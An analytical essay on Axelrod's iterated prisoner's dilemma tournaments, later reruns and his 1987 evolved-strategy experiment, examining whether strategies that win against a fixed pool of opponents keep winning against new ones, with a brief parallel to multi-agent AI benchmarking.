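# Do strategies that win against a fixed pool of opponents also win against new ones? Axelrod's tournaments and the benchmarking of multi-agent systems

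## The prisoner's dilemma, tournaments, and what it means to generalise

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use the game to study how cooperation can arise between self-interested parties. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play it, had every program play every other, and ranked them by average score. Many multi-agent AI benchmarks now work the same way, and developers often train agents against the same opponents used to rank them. Does such a ranking predict how well the strategies will do against new opponents?

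### The game and the tournament

In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs Axelrod used, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore scores more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), and two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

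Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give the general definition in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. The four payoffs are T (the temptation to defect), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The last condition means that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

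Repetition matters because players can now react to what happened earlier. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing a move given the history of the match so far. Four simple ones are enough for this section:

- Tit for tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.
- Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the opponent.
- Grudger cooperates until the opponent's first defection and defects in every round after it.

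If both players know how many rounds there will be, a well-known argument concludes that they should always defect. Both defect in the last round because no later round depends on it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. The argument only works against an opponent who follows it, and TFT doesn't. The best response to TFT over ten rounds (the strategy that scores highest against it) is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points, compared with 14 for defecting throughout.

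A tournament in which every entrant plays every other is a round robin. As Glynatsi, Knight and Harper note in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), performance in a round robin became a common way of evaluating new strategies after Axelrod's tournaments. The score it produces is a weighted average. Let u(i, j) be the points per round that strategy i earns against opponent j, and let w_j be opponent j's share of the pool, meaning the set of opponents that an entrant faces. Then

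S(i) = Σ_j w_j u(i, j),

where the shares add up to 1. In an ordinary round robin each of N entrants has a share of 1/N.

To measure generalisation, we keep u and change the weights. If future opponents appear in proportions v_j, we want to know Σ_j v_j u(i, j), and the sum may include opponents that had no weight in the pool. Chong, Tiño and Yao, in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, define a strategy's generalisation performance as its average performance against all test strategies, which in practice has to be estimated from a sample. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (2019) uses the same idea under the name "maximum expected utility", which means picking whatever has the best expected outcome against a randomly selected opponent. Neither definition specifies where the random opponent comes from, and deciding that is most of the difficulty.

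Payoffs lie between 0 and 5, so the formula does guarantee that moving a tenth of the weight from some opponents to others changes a strategy's score by at most half a point per round. A much smaller change could still reorder the leading strategies, which are often a few hundredths of a point apart.

### Four strategies, ten rounds

The table shows the total points each row's strategy earns in a ten-round match against each column's strategy. Each strategy also plays a copy of itself (self-play), as in Axelrod's tournaments.

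| | TFT | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Grudger | Total without Grudger in the pool | Total with Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 | 99 |
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 50 | 10 | 14 | 74 | 88 |
| Grudger | 30 | 30 | 9 | 30 | – | 99 |

With three entrants, always-defect wins because the 50 points it takes from always-cooperate more than make up for its poor result against TFT. Longer matches would not help TFT. Over n rounds, always-defect scores 2n points more than TFT does against always-cooperate, 1 more against always-defect, and 2n − 4 fewer against TFT, so it finishes exactly 5 points ahead however long the matches are.

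When Grudger joins the pool, always-defect drops from first to last, even though every strategy behaves as before and the earlier matches have the same results. Grudger is another opponent that punishes defection. Always-defect scores 16 points fewer against it than TFT does, which turns a 5-point lead over TFT into an 11-point deficit.

TFT and Grudger tie on 99 because they behave identically against everyone in this pool, but they differ against other opponents. Against an opponent that defects in the first round and then plays TFT, TFT alternates between cooperating and defecting and earns 25 points, while Grudger ends up in mutual defection and earns 13. Against an opponent that defects in the first round and always cooperates afterwards, Grudger earns 45 and TFT earns 29. This pool contains neither opponent, so its scores give no reason to prefer one strategy over the other.

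The rules of a tournament can matter as much as who enters it. Knight (2021) runs the same four strategies for ten rounds in *Axelrod Documentation*, the manual of an open-source library of IPD strategies, and reports scores from a tournament without self-play. Always-defect comes first with 2.6 points a round, TFT and Grudger get 2.3, and always-cooperate gets 2.0. With self-play, always-defect gets 2.2, TFT and Grudger about 2.5, and always-cooperate 2.25. Without self-play, each entrant faces a slightly different pool, and always-defect comes first because it is the only one that never plays against always-defect.

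The manual also reports match wins. Always-defect has three, and the other strategies have none. TFT can never outscore its opponent in a match because it defects only in reply to a defection. It does well through many high-scoring draws. Rankings by wins and by average points measure different things, and the IPD literature mostly uses average points.

Researchers have drawn conclusions from pools not much larger than the four strategies in this toy example. Knight and colleagues complain that many researchers have tested new strategies against small, unrepresentative sets of opponents, and that this biases the conclusions. They attribute the practice partly to missing or incomplete code for older strategies.

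### Why no strategy is best against everyone

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives a short proof that no strategy is best whatever opponents it faces, when the future matters enough. The best response to always-defect is to defect in every round, but the best response to Grudger (FRIEDMAN, in the book) is never to defect, because a single defection forfeits all later cooperation. If each round counts for a fraction δ of the one before, cooperating forever with Grudger is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting from the start is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good once δ reaches one half.

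The proof is correct but open to an objection. A strategy can easily tell the two opponents apart, and it loses almost no points in doing so. Over ten rounds, TFT earns 9 of a possible 10 points against always-defect and 30 of a possible 32 against Grudger (reaching 32 requires defecting in the last round). Perhaps a strategy that probes its opponent and adapts could get close to the best result against every opponent.

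A different pair of opponents rules this out. Opponent A opens with cooperation. It then cooperates forever if the other player's first move was cooperation, and defects forever if it was defection. Opponent B also opens with cooperation but has the rule the other way round: it cooperates forever only with a player who defected first. After the first round neither of them reacts to anything, so the best continuation is always to defect. The highest possible totals over ten rounds are:

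| First move | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| Defect | 14 | 50 |

A player has to make the first move before seeing anything that distinguishes A from B, and that move determines the rest of the match. A player who cooperates on the first move scores at most 12 points against B, out of a possible 50. One who defects scores at most 14 against A, out of a possible 48. Choosing the first move by coin toss gives an average of 31 against either opponent. So no strategy, however elaborate or good at learning, is best against both.

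The choice of opening therefore depends on a guess about how common type A opponents are. If they make up a fraction p of the opponents, opening with cooperation earns 12 + 36p on average and opening with defection earns 50 − 36p. Cooperation is the better opening when p is above 19/36, or about 53%.

A and B are artificial, but more familiar strategies show the same dependence. *The Art of War* (2014) studies populations that contain win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Against win-stay, lose-shift, one zero-determinant strategy (a strategy that forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores) did better than always-defect at low population fractions and worse at high ones. So even with a single type of opponent, the best choice can depend on how common each type is.

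### Three kinds of new opponent

"New opponents" can mean at least three things, and opponents A and B are enough to show how differently they behave.

The mildest case is a fresh draw from the source that supplied the training pool. Suppose the source produces A and B equally often, so that in the long run opening with defection averages 32 points and opening with cooperation averages 30. If the pool happens to contain three As and two Bs, opening with cooperation scores 33.6 there and opening with defection 28.4, so a designer who goes by the tournament picks cooperation. Against fresh opponents, that strategy's average drops to 30, while the rejected one would have earned 32. The designer has overfitted to the pool's chance surplus of As. A bigger pool reduces this risk, but it may need to be much bigger. It takes about 320 opponents for the standard error in the share of As to fall to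 the gap between the true 50% and the roughly 53% at which the better opening changes.

Opponents from a different source are harder to deal with. If another group of designers produces A only a fifth of the time, opening with cooperation earns 19.2 and opening with defection earns 42.8. No amount of data from the first source would have revealed this. Axelrod knew that the outcome depended on who had entered, and wrote of his first tournament that "the results of a single tournament are not definitive". He then ran a second tournament with a wider range of entrants.

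Finally, someone may build an opponent to beat a particular strategy. A builder who knows that a player opens with cooperation sends B and holds the player to 12. If the player opens with defection, the builder sends A and holds the player to 14. The coin toss now helps, because it guarantees an average of 31 as long as the builder can use only A and B. If the builder can also send always-defect, no player can get more than 10.

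Preparing for that worst case alone would be a mistake. Axelrod points out that a chess player can safely assume the opponent will make the most feared move, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In the IPD, the same assumption leads to defection from the start and endless punishment, even with partners who would have cooperated. The outcome also depends on what the builder wants. A builder who wants to hurt TFT over ten rounds sends always-defect, which holds TFT to 9 points but earns only 14 itself. Cooperating until the last round is better for a builder who wants points, since it earns 32, and TFT still gets 27.

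### Does the score hold, and does the order hold?

A tournament result can fail to carry over in two ways. The winner's score may change, or the winner may no longer be the winner. These come apart, because the order of two strategies i and k depends only on the difference between them,

S(i) − S(k) = Σ_j w_j [u(i, j) − u(k, j)].

An opponent that gives both strategies the same payoff adds nothing to this sum, however low the payoff is. New opponents can therefore lower every score without changing the ranking. If the share of always-defect in the three-strategy pool above rises from a third to a half, and the other two strategies split the rest equally, always-defect's score falls from 2.47 points a round to 2.1, TFT's from 2.3 to 1.95 and always-cooperate's from 2.0 to 1.5. The ranking stays the same, although the original scores were poor forecasts of the new ones.

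The opposite happens when the leaders are close together. Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament from the surviving code, and TFT came first with an average of 2.878. They then added strategies from a later tournament run by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. TFT's score fell by just over 2%, to 2.812, and it finished fourth. Its score in the first run was therefore close to its score in the second, even though it was no longer the best strategy available.

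TFT fell from first to fourth because two newcomers and one original entrant, Otto Borufsen's, finished above it. The newcomers' arrival doesn't show whether the original ranking was sound. Borufsen's entry did overtake TFT, but very narrowly. It had trailed TFT by 0.017 points in the original field and led it by 0.013 in the enlarged one.

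## Axelrod's two tournaments and the 2025 rerun with new entrants

TFT won both of Axelrod's tournaments, and the second had more than four times as many entries as the first. Readers have often taken the two wins as evidence that TFT does well against almost anyone. Axelrod published the full table of scores from the first tournament, and the code for the second tournament's strategies survives, so researchers can check how much each win depended on the other entrants.

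### The first tournament

Axelrod invited professional game theorists to submit programs. Most of them had published on the prisoner's dilemma or other game theory. He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added a program called RANDOM, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each entry played every other entry, a copy of itself and RANDOM. Each match lasted 200 rounds, which the entrants knew in advance. Two programs that always cooperated would each score 600 points in a match, and two that always defected would each score 200. Axelrod ran the round robin five times to get steadier averages.

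Most of the entrants already knew that TFT was strong, because Axelrod had sent them a description of a preliminary tournament in which TFT came second and of a variant that TFT won. Many tried to improve on TFT. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted TFT itself, the simplest program in the field, and won with an average of 504.5 points a match. Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.4.

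Axelrod explained the result mainly by two properties. One was being "nice", which meant never defecting first, except possibly in the last couple of rounds. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Two nice programs got about 600 points each when they met, and with eight of them in a field of fifteen, such matches made up more than half of each one's schedule.

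The other property was forgiveness, the willingness to cooperate again after an opponent has defected. Johann Joss had entered a version of TFT that defects 10% of the time after its opponent cooperates. In one match against TFT, the first unprovoked defection by Joss's program led the two programs to take turns defecting for many rounds. A second unprovoked defection in round 25 left both defecting for the rest of the match, and they finished with 236 and 241 points. Axelrod also attributed TFT's success to retaliation, because it punishes a defection immediately, and clarity, because opponents can easily work out what it is doing.

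### How two low-ranked programs ordered the top eight

The nice programs all scored about 600 points against each other, so their order depended on how they did against the other seven. Axelrod found that two of these seven largely determined that order, and called them "kingmakers". They were the entries of James Graaskamp and Leslie Downing, which finished ninth and tenth.

Downing's program estimates how likely its opponent is to cooperate after Downing cooperates, and how likely after Downing defects. It then makes whichever choice would give it the best long-run score if those estimates were right. If the opponent seems to behave the same way in both cases, the best choice is to defect. Both estimates start at one half, so the program always defects in the first two rounds. TFT and the Tideman and Chieruzzi program responded to these defections in a way that pushed the estimates towards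 cooperation. The other six nice programs responded in ways that led to much more defection. Friedman's program (Grudger) got 207 points against Downing, and TFT got 597.

The table gives the points that each nice program earned against the two kingmakers, from Axelrod's published scores, and its average against everyone else.

| Program | Against Downing | Against Graaskamp | Average against the other 13 | Average against all 15 |
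|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 597 | 597 | 490 | 504.5 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 601 | 310 | 507 | 500.4 |
| Nydegger | 158 | 433 | 515 | 485.5 |
| Grofman | 309 | 376 | 503 | 481.9 |
| Shubik | 271 | 348 | 507 | 480.7 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 200 | 319 | 511 | 477.8 |
| Friedman | 207 | 307 | 507 | 473.4 |
| Davis | 194 | 307 | 506 | 471.8 |

Ranking the eight by their points against Downing and Graaskamp alone gives the final order, except that Nydegger drops from third to fifth. Without these two opponents, TFT would have come last of the eight, 13 points behind the next program. Removing only Downing would have put TFT second to Nydegger, and removing only Graaskamp would have put it second to Tideman and Chieruzzi.

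TFT does badly in the reduced field partly because it cooperates too often with RANDOM. It got 441 points in that match, while Friedman's and Davis's programs got 598. It also got only 225 against Joss, though most of the other nice programs did little better.

These figures support Axelrod's case for niceness much better than his case for forgiveness. Without the kingmakers, Downing and Graaskamp, all eight nice programs still average at least 490, and none of the others gets much above 310. But Friedman's program, which never forgives, finished 31 points behind TFT in the full field and would have finished about 17 points ahead of it without those two entrants.

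TFT wasn't the best available response to the full field either. Axelrod tested three more programs against the same opponents, and all of them scored higher than TFT's 504.5:

- Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, averaged 532. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample program, and nobody submitted it.
- Look Ahead, the winner of the preliminary tournament, averaged 520.
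- Revised Downing, which starts by assuming that its opponent is responsive, averaged 542.

So a change to the starting assumptions would have taken Downing from tenth place to first.

### The first tournament under other rules

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) tested how much the format mattered by using Axelrod's scores to recompute the winner under a two-stage format. (Amnon Rapoport, the first author, also co-wrote the program that came sixth. He is not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted TFT.) They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, ran a round robin in each group, and sent the three group winners to a final round robin. They did this for every possible division, 756,756 in all. This total counts each division six times, once for each order of the three groups, which makes no real difference to the percentages.

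TFT reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but it won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30.0%, and Stein and Rapoport won 24.8%.

I would be a weak argument to say that these two programs are therefore better than TFT.

 

Their scores show that both defect in the last two rounds, when there is little time left to punish them. Each gets 600 points from its match with TFT and leaves TFT with 595, which is what 198 rounds of cooperation followed by two defections would produce. In a final against two other nice programs, this trick gives only a one-point lead, 1,796 to 1,795. It also works only if the length of the match is known in advance. The re-analysis does show that TFT needed the low-ranked programs to win, since most of them rarely reach the final.

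The same caution applies to a round robin among the eight nice programs alone. Rapoport and colleagues report that Stein and Rapoport's program won it and that TFT was one of four tied for last place. But in Axelrod's published scores, all eight totals lie between 4,789 and 4,794 points, and TFT is tied with four others at 4,790, one point above Grofman's program. Differences this small are almost no evidence that one program is better than another.

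Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of opponents they outscored. Scott Feld's entry, eleventh on points, came first with twelve wins, and TFT came last with none. The rank correlation between points and wins was −0.103, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, it was −0.45. Rapoport and colleagues argue that most sports count wins and that Axelrod never justified counting points. But he had told the entrants to maximise points, and a player who wants points has no reason to care whether the opponent gets more. The lack of correlation is therefore a better reason to state the criterion clearly than to doubt TFT.

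Finally, they suspect that TFT would lose if the payoffs made a single defection far more damaging than it was in Axelrod's game, and they cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners. They did not rerun Axelrod's tournament with other payoffs, so for his entrants this remains a conjecture.

### The second tournament

Axelrod recruited most of the entrants to his second tournament through announcements in journals for users of small computers, and he invited the original entrants back. He received 62 entries from six countries. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. He again added RANDOM, bringing the field to 63.

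Entrants no longer knew how long a match would last. Each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, and Axelrod drew five match lengths from this distribution (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used them for every pair. This removed the advantage of defecting just before the end.

Entrants to the second tournament could use the results of the first to design their programs (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). All of them had received a detailed analysis of the first tournament, including the programs that would have beaten TFT, and they knew that everyone else had too. The rules allowed anyone to submit any program, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted TFT. It won again, with 434.73 points a match to 433.88 for Danny Champion's entry.

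Nice programs again ranked higher. Fourteen of the top fifteen were nice, and only one of the bottom fifteen was. The programs that would have won the first tournament did much worse in the second. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit for two tats, which came 24th. Two people submitted Revised Downing, which had the highest score against the first field, and their entries came 38th and 40th.

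These programs had overfitted to the first pool. According to Axelrod, some entrants concluded from his report that they should be nice and forgiving, and others that they should exploit people who were. David Gladstein's program, Tester, defects in the first round to see whether the opponent retaliates. If the opponent ever does, Tester cooperates and then plays TFT for the rest of the match. Otherwise it cooperates for two rounds and then defects every other round. Tit for two tats never retaliates, because Tester never defects twice in a row. Tit for two tats got about 227 points a match against Tester, while TFT got 452.

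Tester came only 46th because many other opponents punished it. An exploiter can therefore change the order of the top strategies without ranking near the top itself, much as Downing and Graaskamp did in the first tournament.

### Was the second tournament a fair test?

The second tournament was, in one respect, the right test of whether a winning strategy also wins against new opponents. Axelrod ran the winner of the first tournament, unchanged, against a much larger pool of mostly new programs. The entrants knew which program they had to beat and had months of other people's analysis to help them, but TFT still came first. Success against the first pool did not guarantee this result, since tit for two tats and Revised Downing had both done better than TFT against that pool and failed in the second tournament.

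However, the first tournament's result influenced the new opponents. Entrants had just read that TFT had won and that nice programs did well, and 39 of the 62 entries were nice. Knight and colleagues measured an average cooperation rate of 75% when they reran the tournament, and they attribute it partly to entrants who deliberately imitated TFT or designed their programs to cooperate with programs like it. Axelrod also says that part of TFT's success may come from other programs having been designed with it in mind.

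Being known to opponents helps some winning strategies and hurts others. In a long match of unknown length, someone who knows that the opponent is TFT can do no better than cooperate, which gives TFT 3 points a round. Someone who knows that the opponent is tit for two tats should defect every other round, which gives tit for two tats only 1.5. TFT's ability to do well when opponents recognize it is useful wherever they can study a strategy before meeting it. It is weaker evidence of how TFT would do against opponents designed by people who had never heard of it.

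Axelrod also checked whether the result depended on the mix of entrants. He picked five programs whose scores together predicted the overall ranking well, then recalculated the tournament five times, each time multiplying one program's influence by five. He did the same for the part of the scores that the five didn't explain. TFT won five of these six hypothetical tournaments. In the other, it came second to Robert Leyland's program, which had finished 49th in the real tournament.

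In another simulation, each program's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its score for a thousand generations. TFT kept its lead throughout. Paul Harrington's entry, the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, grew for about two hundred generations and then died out along with the programs it exploited. Both exercises changed the weights of existing opponents. They are good evidence that TFT's win did not depend on the exact proportions, but neither added a new strategy.

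In *Axelrod's Round-Robin Contest in a Classroom Setting*, Yamamoto (2024) repeated the first tournament with eleven new programs written by students, many of them beginning programmers, plus TFT and RANDOM. Matches again lasted 200 rounds, and Yamamoto ran the tournament thirty times. TFT came fifth with 491 points. The winner, with 538, was a variant of Downing's program that opens by cooperating, much like the one that would have won Axelrod's first tournament. The six nice programs took the top six places.

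Yamamoto concludes that Axelrod's results are robust. That seems right about niceness but wrong about TFT's first place. The students had also read Axelrod's book, so they knew at least as much about TFT as the entrants in his second tournament.

### Running the second tournament 25,000 times

Several of the programs in the second tournament make random choices, so its result depended partly on luck. To estimate how much, Knight and colleagues got the original Fortran code for the strategies to run on modern computers, connected it to the Axelrod-Python library, and ran the tournament 25,000 times with Axelrod's five match lengths.

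TFT won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which had come third in 1980, won 31%, and seven other programs shared the rest. So Borufsen's program could quite easily have won the original tournament with the same entrants. It plays much like TFT, but it has ways of getting out of mutual defection and exchanges in which the players take turns defecting. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent looks random or very uncooperative, and if so it starts defecting.

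The rerun's scores, averaged over all runs, agree closely with Axelrod's. Dividing his published scores by the average match length of 151 rounds gives 2.879 points a round for TFT and 2.859 for Borufsen, compared with 2.878 and 2.861 in the rerun. Most programs that changed rank moved by only one to three places.

Champion's program is the main exception. It came second in 1980, with the equivalent of 2.873 points a round, but twelfth in the rerun, with an average of 2.791. Knight and colleagues found that a counter of the opponent's cooperative moves in the program's surviving code doesn't reliably reset between matches. They corrected this bug for their runs but couldn't tell whether it had affected the original result, because the code that ran the tournament itself is lost.

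### Adding one to four newcomers

A tournament winner may owe its success to the choice of entrants as well as to luck. To study the effect of new entrants, Knight and colleagues took 209 strategies from the library that had not been in Axelrod's tournament. They first played all 272 strategies against each other, with 250 repetitions for each match length. They then used the results to work out which strategy would have won Axelrod's tournament with every possible combination of one, two, three or four of the 209 added.

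| Newcomers added | Combinations | Won by TFT | Won by Borufsen's entry | Won by any original entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 98.2% |

Knight and colleagues say that adding one newcomer substantially increases TFT's probability of winning, apparently comparing the 85% here with the 63% from the repeated runs. The two figures don't seem comparable. The percentages in the first row correspond to 177, 31 and 1 of the 209 combinations, so each combination has a single winner, presumably the program with the highest score averaged over the repetitions. Averaging removes most of the luck. With no newcomers, TFT has the highest average and would win 100% on this measure, so adding one newcomer lowers its figure to 85%.

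A single extra opponent among 64 can change the winner because TFT's lead of 0.017 points a round over Borufsen's entry adds up to only about 1.1 points over 63 opponents. A newcomer erases this lead if Borufsen's entry earns at least 1.1 points a round more against it than TFT does. That is a big difference for one opponent, but 31 of the 209 newcomers, each added alone, put Borufsen's entry first.

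Knight and colleagues report that TFT wins 75.4% of the combinations with four newcomers, which looks odd. If the 32 newcomers that stop TFT from winning when added alone always did so, whoever else joined, and the other 177 never did, TFT would win 71.7% of the combinations with two newcomers, 60.6% with three and 51.2% with four. The first two figures almost exactly match the reported ones. Knight and colleagues mention the rise from three newcomers to four but don't explain it. It could be real, since several small effects can add up, but it could also be an error in the calculation, so it would be unwise to base conclusions on it.

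The last column shows that the newcomers almost never win, although the library contains strategies that easily beat every original entry in a more varied field. When all 272 strategies played together, the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Four newcomers make up only 6% of a field of 67, so a strategy still has to do well against Axelrod's entrants to win. Knight and colleagues take this as a sign that the original field suited TFT unusually well, and they call generalising from that tournament "a mistake".

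That verdict is fair as a comment on TFT's rank, but it is too sweeping if it covers everything Axelrod concluded, because the successful programs in the rerun were still mostly cooperative, quick to respond to defection and forgiving. Adding a few strategies to a large field tests whether the winner still wins after a small change in the pool, but it can't show how the winner would do in a field made up mostly of new strategies.

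Adding Stewart and Plotkin's strategies, a larger group, changed the top of the ranking more. TFT fell to fourth, partly because two related but more generous newcomers finished above it. One was generous TFT, which lets some defections go unpunished, and the other was a zero-determinant strategy built on a similar idea. The zero-determinant strategies as a group were scattered through the ranking. The field remained very cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of about 73%, so conditions still suited TFT, but more forgiving strategies overtook it.

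### The original field with noise

Axelrod's tournaments had no noise, meaning a small chance that a player's chosen move is flipped. Noise is a particular problem for TFT. If one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another error either restores cooperation or leaves them stuck in mutual defection. With a 1% chance of error per move, the two players together make a mistake about once every 50 rounds. In a very long match, they would spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points each per round, instead of the nearly 3 they could have had.

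Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive the opponent's previous move, and TFT won again. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of flipping each move, and TFT lost. Borufsen's entry finished ahead of TFT but came only tenth, and several programs from the middle of the original ranking moved to the top. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time and TFT 70%.

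The two reruns used different opponents and different kinds of error, so their results do not contradict each other. Knight and colleagues add that their test is not entirely fair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have written programs that could recover from mistakes if the original rules had included them.

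## Axelrod's 1987 experiment: evolving strategies against eight fixed opponents

The entrants to Axelrod's tournaments wrote their programs by hand and had to guess which opponents they would face. In *Evolving New Strategies*, Axelrod (1987) instead used a computer to evolve strategies by trial and error against eight fixed opponents. In about a quarter of the runs, the resulting strategies scored well above TFT. Axelrod doubted that they would do as well against other opponents.

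### Eight opponents in place of sixty-three

The eight opponents were entries from the second tournament. Axelrod found that programs' scores against these eight accounted for 98% of the variance in their average scores against the whole field. In 1980 he had used five representatives to build hypothetical versions of the tournament.

The prediction comes from a regression, which multiplies the points a program earns in a 151-round match against each representative by that representative's weight, sums the eight results, and adds a constant of 110.55.

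| Representative | Weight | Equivalent number of opponents in a field of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised State Transition | 0.1574 | 9.9 |
| TFT with Check for Random | 0.1506 | 9.5 |
| Discoverer | 0.1185 | 7.5 |
| Tranquilizer | 0.0876 | 5.5 |
| Adjuster | 0.0579 | 3.6 |
| Slow-Never | 0.0492 | 3.1 |
| Tester | 0.0487 | 3.1 |
| Fink | 0.0463 | 2.9 |

In the tournament, each opponent counted for 1/63 of a program's average, or about 0.016. The representatives' weights are three to ten times as large because each one also represents other entries. The representatives did not have to be strong players. TFT with Check for Random came sixth, but Tester, the program that exploited tit for two tats, came 46th.

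The formula separates good entries from bad ones, but despite the 98% figure, it isn't precise enough to reliably identify the best of the good ones. It gives TFT 428 points, nearly 7 fewer than the 434.73 that TFT averaged, and that error is much larger than TFT's 0.85-point lead over the runner-up.

### How the algorithm bred strategies

Each strategy's move in this experiment depended only on the previous three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible three-round histories. A strategy is a table that lists a move, cooperate or defect, for each history. TFT, for example, is the table with "cooperate" in the 32 entries where the opponent has just cooperated and "defect" in the other 32.

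A match starts with no previous rounds to look up, so six more entries supply both players' moves in three imaginary earlier rounds. This brings the total to 70 entries, or "genes", and allows 2^70 possible tables (about 10^21), although some of them behave identically.

To search this space, Axelrod used a genetic algorithm, a method that the computer scientist John Holland had modelled on biological evolution. Each run had these steps:

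1. The computer creates 20 strategies with random genes.
2. Each strategy plays 151 rounds against each of the eight representatives and receives a score from the weighted formula.
3. A strategy with an average score gets one mating. A strategy one standard deviation above the average gets two, and a strategy one standard deviation below it gets none.
4. The computer pairs the successful strategies at random, and each mating produces two offspring. It cuts the parents' strings of genes at the same point and swaps the pieces (crossover), then occasionally flips a gene (mutation). The rates averaged one crossover and half a mutation per strategy.
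5. The offspring replace their parents, and the process repeats for 50 generations.

A run therefore tried at most 1,000 of the 10^21 tables. Axelrod did 40 runs under identical conditions to see how much the outcome varied.

### What evolved

By the end of a typical run, the median member of the population did as well as TFT. Most of the evolved strategies also played like TFT, making the same choice in 95% of cases. They kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, defected when the opponent defected without warning, and went back to cooperating once the opponent did. After three rounds of mutual defection, they kept defecting. They cooperated almost completely with seven of the representatives. They did badly only against Adjuster, which varies its rate of defection to try to exploit the other player, and TFT also does badly against it.

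In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy scored at least 450, Axelrod's threshold for doing substantially better than TFT. Mutual cooperation with all eight representatives in every round would give only 435 on the formula, so these strategies must have averaged more than 3 points a round against at least one of them. Axelrod reports that they exploited one representative, which led to somewhat less cooperation with two others.

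They did this by giving up niceness. They always defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, and used the opponent's reaction to decide what to do next. With most of the unexploitable representatives, they "apologised" and got back to mutual cooperation. With the exploitable one, they responded differently and kept exploiting it. According to Axelrod, none of the tournament entries could tell opponents apart and exploit a weak one without getting into too much trouble with the rest.

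Axelrod doesn't name the victim, but the weights suggest which representatives it could have been. Defecting for 151 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates earns 302 points more than mutual cooperation does. Even that would add only 15 points to the formula score if the victim were Tester, too few to raise it from 428 to 450, whereas 140 extra points against Revised State Transition would be enough. The victim was therefore probably one of the four representatives with the largest weights.

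Axelrod also explains why most runs never found this kind of strategy. A TFT-like strategy that mutates to defect first is penalised straight away, and it gains nothing unless it already has genes that exploit the opponent's reaction. Populations therefore got stuck at TFT's level. Crossover seems to have helped them escape. In another 40 runs, in which each offspring had only one parent, 5 populations did substantially better than TFT, compared with 11 in the runs with crossover. The difference is barely significant at the 5% level, and only on a one-tailed test. If it is real, crossover made specialisation more likely by improving the search.

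Axelrod wrote that the specialists were better than TFT against eight opponents in fixed proportions, but "probably not very robust in other environments". One reason was that the algorithm had found them by trying many individuals over many generations in an environment that never changed. The other was that if each opponent's share of the population depended on its score, the program they exploited would become rarer and they would lose their advantage, as Harrington's entry did in the population simulation of the second tournament.

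### Why a 98% predictor can fail

Both of these reasons concern a change in the opponents. Even without such a change, the specialists might have done worse than expected in the original tournament, whose field the eight representatives stood for. This is an inference from how the regression works, and Axelrod does not make the argument.

A regression weight describes a pattern among the programs used to fit it. Revised State Transition has the weight of about ten opponents because entries that scored well against it tended to score well against others too. If a strategy earns 100 more points against Revised State Transition and the same as before against the other seven, the formula raises its predicted tournament average by 15.7 points. But that match makes up only 1/63 of the real average, so the extra 100 points raise it by 1.6. The prediction is right only if the strategy's scores against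 opponents outside the eight raise its average by the other 14 points.

A specialist may not get those points. Suppose it raises its score from 428 to 450 by taking an extra 140 points from Revised State Transition, with a trick that works on no other program. Its average against the full field rises by only 2.2 points, and its opening defection may lose it points against some of the other 55 programs. Against an opponent like Grudger, a program that defects first can get at most 155 points, compared with 453 for cooperating throughout. One such opponent in a field of 63 lowers the average by 4.7 points, more than the 2.2 gained.

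The trick might have worked on other entries too. If it had worked equally well on all ten or so opponents that Revised State Transition represents, the formula would have been about right. We can't tell from the regression, because it was fitted to entries that, by Axelrod's account, did not play this way. A score of 450 is also well above the highest average in the data, 434.73.

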